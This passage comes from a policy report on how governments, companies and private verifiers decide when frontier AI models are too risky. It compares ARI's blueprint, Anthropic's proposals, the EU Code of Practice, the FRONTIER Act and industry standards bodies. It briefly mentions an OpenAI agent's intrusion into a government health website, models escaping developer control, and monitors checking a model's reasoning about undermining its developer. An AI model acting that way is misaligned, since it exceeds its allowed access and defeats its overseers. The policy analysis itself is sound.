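OpenAI also judges the result. Its internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of its parent foundation's board oversees them. For now, meeting the burden of proof mostly means that one part of OpenAI convinces another. Outside evaluators will test some of the underlying claims, including whether OpenAI's monitors could detect a model's reasoning about undermining its developer, but OpenAI still decides whether to proceed.

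### Who decides that a threshold has been met

Even a precise threshold has no effect until someone decides that a model has reached it. According to Coulton (2025), OpenAI chose in December 2025 to plan as though new models could pose a "high" risk, and it strengthened its safeguards accordingly. A developer that is unsure whether a model has reached a threshold can take the same precaution or wait for stronger evidence.

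Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on the danger that AI could speed up AI research, making models more capable faster than people can develop safeguards for them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section in May. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR questioned Anthropic's survey evidence because its own research had found that people's answers to similar surveys were poorly calibrated. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely, a possibility Anthropic had missed in its argument. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report broadly as the updated review anticipated.

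Anthropic's August report still rated the risk from automated research "low", but according to rud.is, it did so with less confidence because the company's models had reached the top of its best tests. The company acknowledged that AI had made its research significantly faster. But it did not believe AI had yet doubled the speed of that work, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported.

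That comparison is hard to check, even with full access to the data, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have worked without AI. The objection METR raised in February to the survey evidence would also apply to an estimate based on employees' impressions. If Anthropic instead measured how much faster its models were improving than a year or two earlier, it might get a different answer from the same work. A company that chooses the measure has some control over when it reaches its own threshold.

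Anthropic wrote the reports and held the internal data. METR could criticize the company's reasoning and press for revisions, but Anthropic decided the risk rating. SB 53 wouldn't necessarily give an official much more power than METR had, because its ban on misleading statements exempts underestimates that are honest and reasonable. California's Attorney General could challenge a "low" rating under that ban only by arguing that it was dishonest or unreasonable, and the company would hold much of the evidence.

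## Requirements written by legislatures and agencies

An official who wanted to overrule Anthropic's "low" rating would need a standard to judge it by and the power to act on the result. Several proposals from 2026 would supply one or both. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which criticized SB 53 for setting no minimum, published the fullest of these, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August. It would keep published safety frameworks but have the federal government decide what they must contain.

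### The ARI blueprint

The blueprint applies to companies that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each company's framework would cover five kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; offensive cyber capability; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each, the company would explain how it tests for the risk, why those tests are sufficient, which results trigger safeguards and when it notifies the government. The regulator could add to this list but not remove anything from it.

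California already asks for much of this. The blueprint goes further because the regulator would also set minimum standards for the answers and revise them on a fixed cycle. The regulator would draw on developers' research and published commitments, analysis by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, independent studies and its own examiners' findings. ARI accepts that developers have the deepest technical expertise, but says that "input is different from authorship". The regulator would use the best current practice as evidence of what is possible, but could require more. If one developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the regulator could require it of every developer in the next cycle. A company might welcome that if the new requirement cost its rivals more, but otherwise it might not disclose the safeguards it could provide.

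The standards could change form but never give the public a lower margin of safety than the previous cycle did. This would prevent retreats like those OpenAI and Anthropic made from their earlier promises. The rule may be hard to apply, because measuring a margin of safety means estimating risk. Suppose the first standards limit each criminal group's chance of getting useful help from the cyber model to 5 percent, and twenty groups are trying. Developers then add identity checks that turn away half the groups. The regulator could relax the limit to 10 percent, since 10 × 0.10 × 1/2,000 still comes to 1 in 2,000 a year, but only if it trusts the estimate that the checks turn away half. If it later learned that there had only ever been two groups, the first standard would have been ten times stricter than anyone intended. Relaxing it would correct that mistake but leave the public less safe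 than before.

ARI would have officials assess compliance and adequacy separately. Accredited private firms might eventually check some of the compliance, but the government would never delegate the judgment of adequacy, because that judgment also shapes the next set of standards. A standing team, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine each company's practices while other officials tested its models. The officials testing a model could find that it had crossed a threshold and the company had done nothing about it, while the team examining the company could find that it had never run the test.

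Companies would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI had taken over their research, and report any material change within four business days. The reports would rely on quantities an examiner can audit, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person checks. Companies' own estimates of the labor saved would only supplement these measures. Relying on auditable quantities would avoid part of the problem METR found in Anthropic's survey evidence.

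The burden of proof would depend on how the government tried to stop a model. Each framework would have to include conditions for stopping development or deployment. If the adequacy of a safeguard were disputed, the company would halt until the dispute was resolved, so doubt would count against the developer. In an emergency, a senior official could order an immediate halt to training, internal use or release, or recall a model already on sale. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. If it had, the order would stay in force during an expedited hearing, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To win the extension, the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

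A 1 in 2,000 chance per year of a billion-dollar attack would hardly count as imminent, so the regulator would have to deal with the cyber model through its ordinary standards. The blueprint doesn't propose a number for those standards and leaves the regulator to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Anthropic's proposals and the Australian plan

Anthropic published its own proposal on 10 June 2026, together with an essay by Amodei. As Turan (2026) reports, Amodei argued that frontier models, like airplanes, should have to pass technical tests, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fail.

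Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and have an independent evaluator review it. The framework offers several options for blocking unsafe models. An agency might fine a developer, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. One optional limit would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency could act only if the required reports were missing, the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe.

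Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic gave to members of Congress. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

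On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation with broader powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would assess risks whenever they began a new model or started using one internally, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Hot Air, 2026), a hostile opinion column that summarizes the proposal in detail, describes a qualified agency that would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. The agency could block training as well as deployment without having to show that a catastrophe was imminent.

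Australia announced its plan for mandatory frontier AI protections on 10 November, the same day it released recommendations from a review of an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties: security controls, risk management, independent evaluation, rapid incident reporting, published frameworks and adaptation to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce them with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The government hasn't yet defined what counts as a frontier AI company or a "serious risk".

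| Proposal | Who sets the threshold | Who can block a model | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI's blueprint | Developer, subject to the regulator's minimum standards | Government, by enforcing the framework's stopping conditions or by an emergency order that a court must extend | A disputed or inadequate safeguard; in an emergency, substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm |
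| Anthropic's June framework | Mostly the developer, with an outside evaluator's review | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Missing or poor evaluations, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The statute | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophe from one of three causes |
| Amodei's outline | An agency | An agency, through a defined process | A model that reaches a capability threshold without the required safeguards |
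| Australia's plan | Not yet decided | No blocking power announced | Not yet decided |

These differences would matter if government testers put the cyber model's risk at 1 in 200 a year while its developer and the outside evaluator put it at 1 in 2,000. Under the ARI blueprint, the developer would have to wait until the dispute over its safeguards was resolved. Under Anthropic's June framework with the optional limit, the agency couldn't use its own figure, so it could act only if 1 in 2,000 counted as a significant risk. Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that a 1 in 200 yearly chance was a near-term risk. Under Amodei's outline, the agency could block the model if it broke into a test network and lacked the required safeguards, without having to estimate how many gangs would attack.

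If an agency can act only on what the company or its evaluator finds, the company has a reason to write a reassuring report. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a company such as xAI or Meta could not easily game. Amodei's outline reduces that problem by giving the agency its own thresholds and possibly its own tests, but someone would have to choose the thresholds well.

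The outline also includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a developer trains a significantly more capable model, during which the developer couldn't use it to improve future models. The agency could extend the wait substantially. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait in the meantime. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI objects that even the longer wait would let AI progress speed up dramatically.

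Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), which relays Yoon's objection, also quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy institute. Bullock agrees with much of the November essay but points out that the October draft, the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted, doesn't do what the essay recommends. The draft limits government power much more tightly than the essay proposes. It also leaves automated AI research off its list of causes, although Anthropic's June framework listed it among the four main risks. Amodei has promised to make legislation based on the essay one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that legislators could test that promise by writing such a bill and asking Anthropic to support it.

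### Blocking models without published criteria

The US government has already stopped models from reaching customers, without the kind of standards ARI proposes. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 directed officials to assess the cyber capabilities of AI models. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

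The tests that determine the threshold are classified. Participation is voluntary, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still asked whether the government might use its early access to impose "soft mandates".

Within two weeks of the order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department invoked national security under a different law and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers the next day. On 18 June, the White House and Anthropic reportedly began drafting a joint framework for assessing risks (Miami Herald, 2026). The models returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis of what it called a "de facto" licensing system.

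Export law was poorly suited to the danger. An American criminal can misuse a cyber model as easily as a foreign one, and a foreign hospital may need it to repair its systems. A company that doesn't check its users' nationality also has no simple way to exclude only foreigners. According to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), a Hungarian news report, Representative Ted Lieu criticized the department for having to resort to an export law. His bill would require developers to keep the means to suspend or shut down their systems.

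The order did work fast, but other developers got no public account of which abilities would bring a similar order or which safeguards would prevent one. Outsiders also couldn't tell what had become safer by 1 July. In August, ARI described the administration as regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". An emergency order under ARI's blueprint would take effect just as quickly, but the government would soon have to defend it in court to keep it in force.

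The Volkswagen case is a good reason to keep the test questions secret. The government could still announce which ability matters, such as breaking into a well-defended network unaided, and what a developer must do once its model has that ability.

### When a threshold stops tracking danger

Legislators often regulate something easy to measure as a proxy for what concerns them. Rule misspecification occurs when the proxy no longer tracks the rule's purpose. The threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, is a proxy for dangerous ability. It worked reasonably well while better models needed more computing power, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less.

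The table shows how this could happen to a model like the cyber model. It uses invented figures and assumes that the computing power needed for the same ability falls by two-thirds each year.

| Year of training | Operations needed | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 2026 | 5 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2027 | 1.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2028 | 5.6 × 10^24 | No | No |

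The model is as dangerous in 2028 as it was in 2025, but neither threshold covers it any longer. A weaker model might still exceed both if a company trained it inefficiently.

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial stage. According to a reply there, Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more.

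Whether smaller models escape regulation depends on how each law counts training compute. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Anthropic's figure covers nearly the same things, so on a plain reading a Claude model below 10^26 operations isn't a "frontier model" there. The act still covers Anthropic as a company if it has trained, or begun to train, one model above the threshold. But the duties to write a framework and publish a report before release apply only to a company's frontier models. Anthropic also publishes safety documents for smaller models, including Haiku 5.5, whose test results IT之家 cites, but a less careful company could leave such models out.

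New York uses the same figure and took much of its wording from California, so it probably counts computation in a similar way. The European threshold is a tenth as high, and under the EU AI Act's recitals, the total includes computation for all work meant to improve a model before release, such as generating synthetic training data. This can make a large difference for a small model trained on a larger model's answers, because Europe counts the computation used to produce those answers and California's definition doesn't mention it. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Many Claude models that California's definition leaves out may therefore be covered in Europe.

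Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 operations would have a similar effect in the United States. A critic quoted by Hot Air calls that figure stale, saying frontier models now use about 10^27. Kaplan's disclosure a few days later contradicts that estimate for most Claude models. The critic also worries about smaller companies, but the June framework would exempt any that fell below both its revenue and spending limits.

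Someone has to keep the computing-power threshold up to date. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, but the changes take effect only if the legislature enacts them. ARI would have the regulator adjust the threshold directly and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability. LawAI (2025) called computing power an excellent initial filter but recommended combining it with other tools, particularly capability tests.

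A legislature could also use computing power or spending only to decide which companies to regulate, then apply the duties to those companies' most capable models, however much training the models needed. This would follow Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of regulating the whole company, and it would cover the Claude models that California's definition misses. Like their idea, though, it would miss small developers. According to the LessWrong post, proposed international agreements that would monitor only large computing clusters have the same weakness.

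### Whether agencies can do this well

The case for having governments write safety requirements is weakest where the technology changes fastest. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to a walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a whole day to say hello. A legislature can avoid some of the delay by setting an agency's powers in law and letting the agency write the standards. Even an annual review of those standards might be too slow. At the rate Cotra and colleagues calculated for 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss would fall in one year by about two-thirds as much as it has fallen in total since GPT-3.5.

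ARI doesn't specify the length of its cycle, so oversight between reviews might depend largely on the quarterly reports and emergency powers. Neither can be used to fix a bad test, although rules on securing model weights or reporting incidents would need updating less often than tests would.

Agencies also need people who can judge a developer's answers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a separate proposal that OpenAI made in June and concluded that most of what it would need to work didn't yet exist, including institutions to assess developers. Anthropic also acknowledges that no mature system of independent evaluation exists. ARI would give the government dedicated hiring powers, and it expects the number of examinations to strain the agency more than a lack of competence would. The US pipeline regulator's trouble hiring suggests that this expectation is optimistic.

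Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project have a more fundamental objection. According to Common Dreams, they argue that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers. If they are right, developers can't reliably judge their own models either, so the argument is no reason to leave the decision with companies. It instead supports rules that don't depend on such judgments, such as the ban on superintelligent AI proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, or ARI's requirement to halt while a safeguard is in dispute. Those rules would also hold back some safe models. On the earlier figures, each year the cyber model was delayed would cost small hospitals and businesses $3 million in savings.

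Westover and Sheffield also warn that companies might keep acting dangerously with a regulator's "stamp of approval". Hot Air alleges that Anthropic and its associates have built or funded the only organizations able to run the evaluations that Amodei wants to require. The column relies heavily on claims about personal and financial ties and doesn't show that any evaluator changed a finding. Still, a regulator in a small field will have to recruit from the companies it oversees, or from groups close to them. ARI proposes rotating examiners, restricting job moves between examiners and developers, and reserving every binding decision for the government. These measures could make favoritism harder, but officials would still depend on developers for most of their information.

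Regulation by agency also gives power to politicians who may not want to use it or may use it selectively. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" in September 2026, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An administration with that view could set very low standards. ARI's rule against reducing safety margins would not help if the first standards were weak.

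Another danger is that an agency will use its authority selectively. Three months before the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, Anthropic had sued the Pentagon after being labeled a national security threat. Without published criteria, outsiders have little way to tell whether the order was a response to the models or part of that conflict. Anthropic suggests requiring agencies to hold equally capable models to the same standards, with quick review by a court. To enforce that requirement, a judge would need a known standard against which to compare the agency's treatment of different companies.

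ARI and Amodei would let states adopt stricter rules, which would offer some protection if the federal agency proved weak. But Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

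## Codes of practice, standards bodies and private verifiers

A judge needs a written standard to decide whether an agency treated two companies alike, but the agency doesn't have to write it. A legislature can set a goal and leave the details to independent experts, a standards body or the industry. It can also let private firms judge whether a company has met the goal. The European Union relied on outside experts for the details and kept the final judgment for its own officials. In the United States, the main federal bill would leave most of the judging to private firms.

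### The European Code of Practice

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, partly through adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware adequately secure. The Act does not specify how thorough the evaluation must be or how much risk may remain.

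The Code of Practice supplies much of that detail. The AI Office organized the drafting and appointed thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead it. Nearly a thousand companies, academics, campaign groups and others took part, and the developers met the experts in separate workshops. The experts published the final text in July 2025, two months after the Act's deadline. On 1 August, the Commission and the member states endorsed it as an adequate way to comply with the Act. The experts had less of a stake in the result than a company has in its own framework. But developers had some leverage, because signing was voluntary and a code that nobody signed would have achieved little.

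The Code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. For every systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and justify how it decides which tiers are acceptable. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something.

For the cyber model from the hospital example, the tiers might be finding flaws in small programs, writing working attack code, and breaking into a well-defended network unaided. The developer might accept the second tier with a filter in place and rule out the third. As a safety margin, the developer could treat the model as having reached the third tier once it can break in with a few hints from a person.

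Both the EU's Code and California let the company decide how much risk is acceptable, but the Code is stricter about what the company does after that. A signatory commits to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, hold it back or withdraw it. It also has to send the AI Office its framework and a report on each model, and explain why it set its limit where it did. California requires a developer only to describe how it reviews its safeguards before release.

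Signing makes a company's legal position more predictable. The company can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments. The Act also requires the Commission to take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, have to defend their own methods of compliance. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

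But by the Code's own terms, following it isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies (mainly CEN and CENELEC) write at the Commission's request, would offer stronger protection. Under the Act, a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers, so an official who disagreed would have to rebut that presumption. Standards bodies are slow, however. They missed an April 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk systems such as hiring software, where the technology changes more slowly than at the frontier. Industry also supplies many of the experts who write standards, so a weak standard could protect the companies that helped to write it.

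The AI Office can disagree with a developer even if the developer has followed the Code. It can demand documents, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. If the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require further safeguards. It can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Office put the cyber model's risk at 1 in 200 a year and the developer put it at 1 in 2,000, the Office could act on its own figure if it could substantiate that figure.

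The Office has barely begun to use these powers, and developers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers therefore know little about how the Office will judge their chosen tiers and margins. Its early decisions may define acceptable risk more precisely than the Code does.

### Auditors and verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would use separate private reviewers to judge compliance and adequacy. An earlier June draft from its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have had licensed verifiers both audit large developers' compliance and assess whether their frameworks were adequate, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

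Under the July bill, a developer would count as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A large developer would have to publish a framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had done so. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the findings. The auditor's report would be much like the one in Illinois.

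Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for models that only employees use. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days if it found that an earlier favorable judgment no longer held.

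The FRONTIER Act does define adequacy. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is close to the earlier cost-benefit test. With benefits of $3 million a year, the cyber model passes if the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack is below 0.3 percent.

On a literal reading, the definition allows very dangerous models if they are also very useful. If the cyber model also wrote ordinary software, and this was worth $400 million a year to its users, it would pass even with a 39 percent chance each year of a billion-dollar attack. The definition doesn't account for whether a cheap safeguard could remove most of the danger, whether the people who benefit are the ones who would be harmed, or how a public release compares with a more limited one.

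A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could correct some of this by setting minimum requirements for frameworks and for verifiers' assessments. The bill requires the official to review the framework requirements every year, so companies would face a minimum standard that California's law lacks. The bill's list of harms is also wider than California's and includes help with a cyber weapon if that help isn't publicly available. This might cover the gang that uses the model as an assistant in its attack on the hospital.

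Supporters like that the bill leaves the methods open. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls it the most promising legislative proposal so far because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. Each applicant would submit its own tests and metrics, and the Under Secretary would license it as a verifier only after finding the whole plan adequate. Two verifiers could therefore test the same AI model differently and reach opposite verdicts. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a staff member of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this approach, compares verification to a crash test. A crash-test laboratory, however, follows a published procedure that gives every car the same collision.

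### What happens after a bad verdict

Suppose the verifier decides that the cyber model isn't safe enough without the identity checks from the earlier example. It sends its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has fourteen days to respond, and says it won't introduce the checks. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on that response. Within thirty days of receiving the findings, the developer must send the government a report that includes the opinion and publish a redacted version of the verifier's assessment.

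A developer that rejects a recommendation might be free to carry on. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, refusing the verifier access or not filing the report, but it contains no equivalent penalty for rejecting a recommendation. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase appears among the rules for verifiers, so a developer could argue that it doesn't apply to developers.

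The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only if it posed an "imminent" catastrophic risk, defined as present or impending. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional suspension order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the danger persisted. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. A model with a 1 in 200 yearly chance of causing a disaster would fail the benefit test, but the danger would hardly be imminent. The verifier would therefore find the safeguards inadequate, but the government might be unable to act.

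Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but asked for a "fuller range of tools" to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The simplest change would be to let the Under Secretary turn a verifier's recommendation into an order after hearing the developer's objections. A government official would then make the final decision on adequacy, as ARI wants, but private experts would do most of the work beforehand.

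The section on emergency orders would also prevent a repeat of June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's models off the market. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only under this section. The Secretary would have to give written reasons and state what the company must do to have the order lifted.

One weakness of the bill is that the Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, even though developers keep needing less computation for the same ability. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another weakness, listing the many rules and reporting systems that the bill requires from an office it hardly establishes. The bill allows 180 days for the first rules, including those on licensing verifiers.

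The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte told a conference that he hoped for a hearing in November and thought the various AI bills could be combined for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that it was still unclear how Congress would approach AI.

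### Government review and the state laws

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs the House Commission on AI, wants the government to review models. He said the voluntary scheme in the June executive order "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026)). His American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review with a possible 30-day extension. A company could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but it could also release it if the agency missed its deadline.

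Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The point about clearances is strong for the cyber model, because an intelligence agency may know things about criminal gangs that a private verifier would have to guess. The agency's advantage is smaller for risks such as a model escaping its developer's control, where the best evidence is inside the company. The agency would review a model before release or after a major change, whereas a verifier under the FRONTIER Act would follow the company continuously.

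The deadline protects companies from indefinite delay, but it makes the safeguard depend on the agency's staffing. If developers submitted twelve models in a month and the agency had the staff to review only eight, the other four could reach the market unreviewed when the deadline passed.

The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 cover only compliance. California legislators proposed two relevant bills in 2025, but neither became law that year. SB 813, as introduced, would have had the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in court. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. In July 2026, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gave SB 53 as its Californian example of the state laws that the FRONTIER Act would displace.

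| Arrangement | Question for the reviewer | Who chooses the reviewer | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Did the company follow its framework? | The company | The state can penalize a breach |
| FRONTIER Act audit | Did the company follow its framework? | The company | The government can seek penalties and a court order |
| FRONTIER Act verifier | Do the benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk? | The company, from licensed bodies | The company must respond; the government can suspend the model if the risk is imminent |
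| Gottheimer's bill | Could the model enable serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological threats? | The statute names the NSA | The company generally can't release the model until it carries out the recommendations |

### Standards bodies run by the industry

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI that would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe FINRA as an industry-funded organization that oversees brokers under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision. The AI labs would likewise pay for the new body, and it could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous (The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*). Independent technical experts and representatives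 of open-source developers would sit on its board, SiliconANGLE reports.

The body proposed by Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis would write test protocols and run the tests with federal agencies and the national laboratories. A model would have to pass these tests before its developer could deploy it in the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. Hassabis told Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted the body to be operating "before year-end". A week later, Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering such a body under the SEC.

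FINRA's power comes from the law. A broker that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel its members and whose rules the SEC approves. An expelled broker loses most of its business. Without similar legislation, a developer that failed an AI standards body's test could leave the body. According to Fortune, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them, but it has little experience of judging whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

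The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body, and OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) said that the labs had first wanted federal oversight but now reportedly planned their own authority, still modelled on FINRA.

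A standards body founded by AI developers could agree on common tests quickly, since its founders know the technology and could share what they have learned from failures. Common tests would also make companies' safety frameworks easier to compare. But the founders would be setting standards for themselves and possibly for smaller rivals. They could choose tests that their own models already pass, or tests too expensive for a new company to afford. Without a supervisor like the SEC, which oversees FINRA, nobody outside the industry would have to approve the rules.

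### The White House accord and evaluators inside the labs

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

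Trump and top AI leaders agreed to a voluntary accord on AI standards, and Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026)). He also called the accord "morally binding". It carries no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026)). The companies don't have to publish the audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

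The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees an advantage in letting labs choose an auditor without government licensing, because this avoids the usual problems of licensing. It suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that broke its public promise, a theory similar to the one behind California's lawsuit against OpenAI. But it also asks who would decide whether a company's controls were "robust", and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. Unless the first question is answered, each auditor has to supply its own definition of adequacy, and a company can choose the auditor whose definition it prefers. The Cato Institute adds that a new lab that never signed the accord would have no obligations under it unless courts treated it as the industry's standard practice.

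Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organizations, each of which works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

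Evaluators who work inside an AI company can see results from a model still in training, ask the engineers about them and notice when a test was never run, which most outside auditors cannot do. But they have less power than bank examiners, who work for a government that can restrict a bank's business. METR can only publish a damaging report and rely on the company's concern for its reputation. Anthropic and OpenAI also let the evaluators in voluntarily, and no law stops them from ending the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

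### Regulatory markets and private governance

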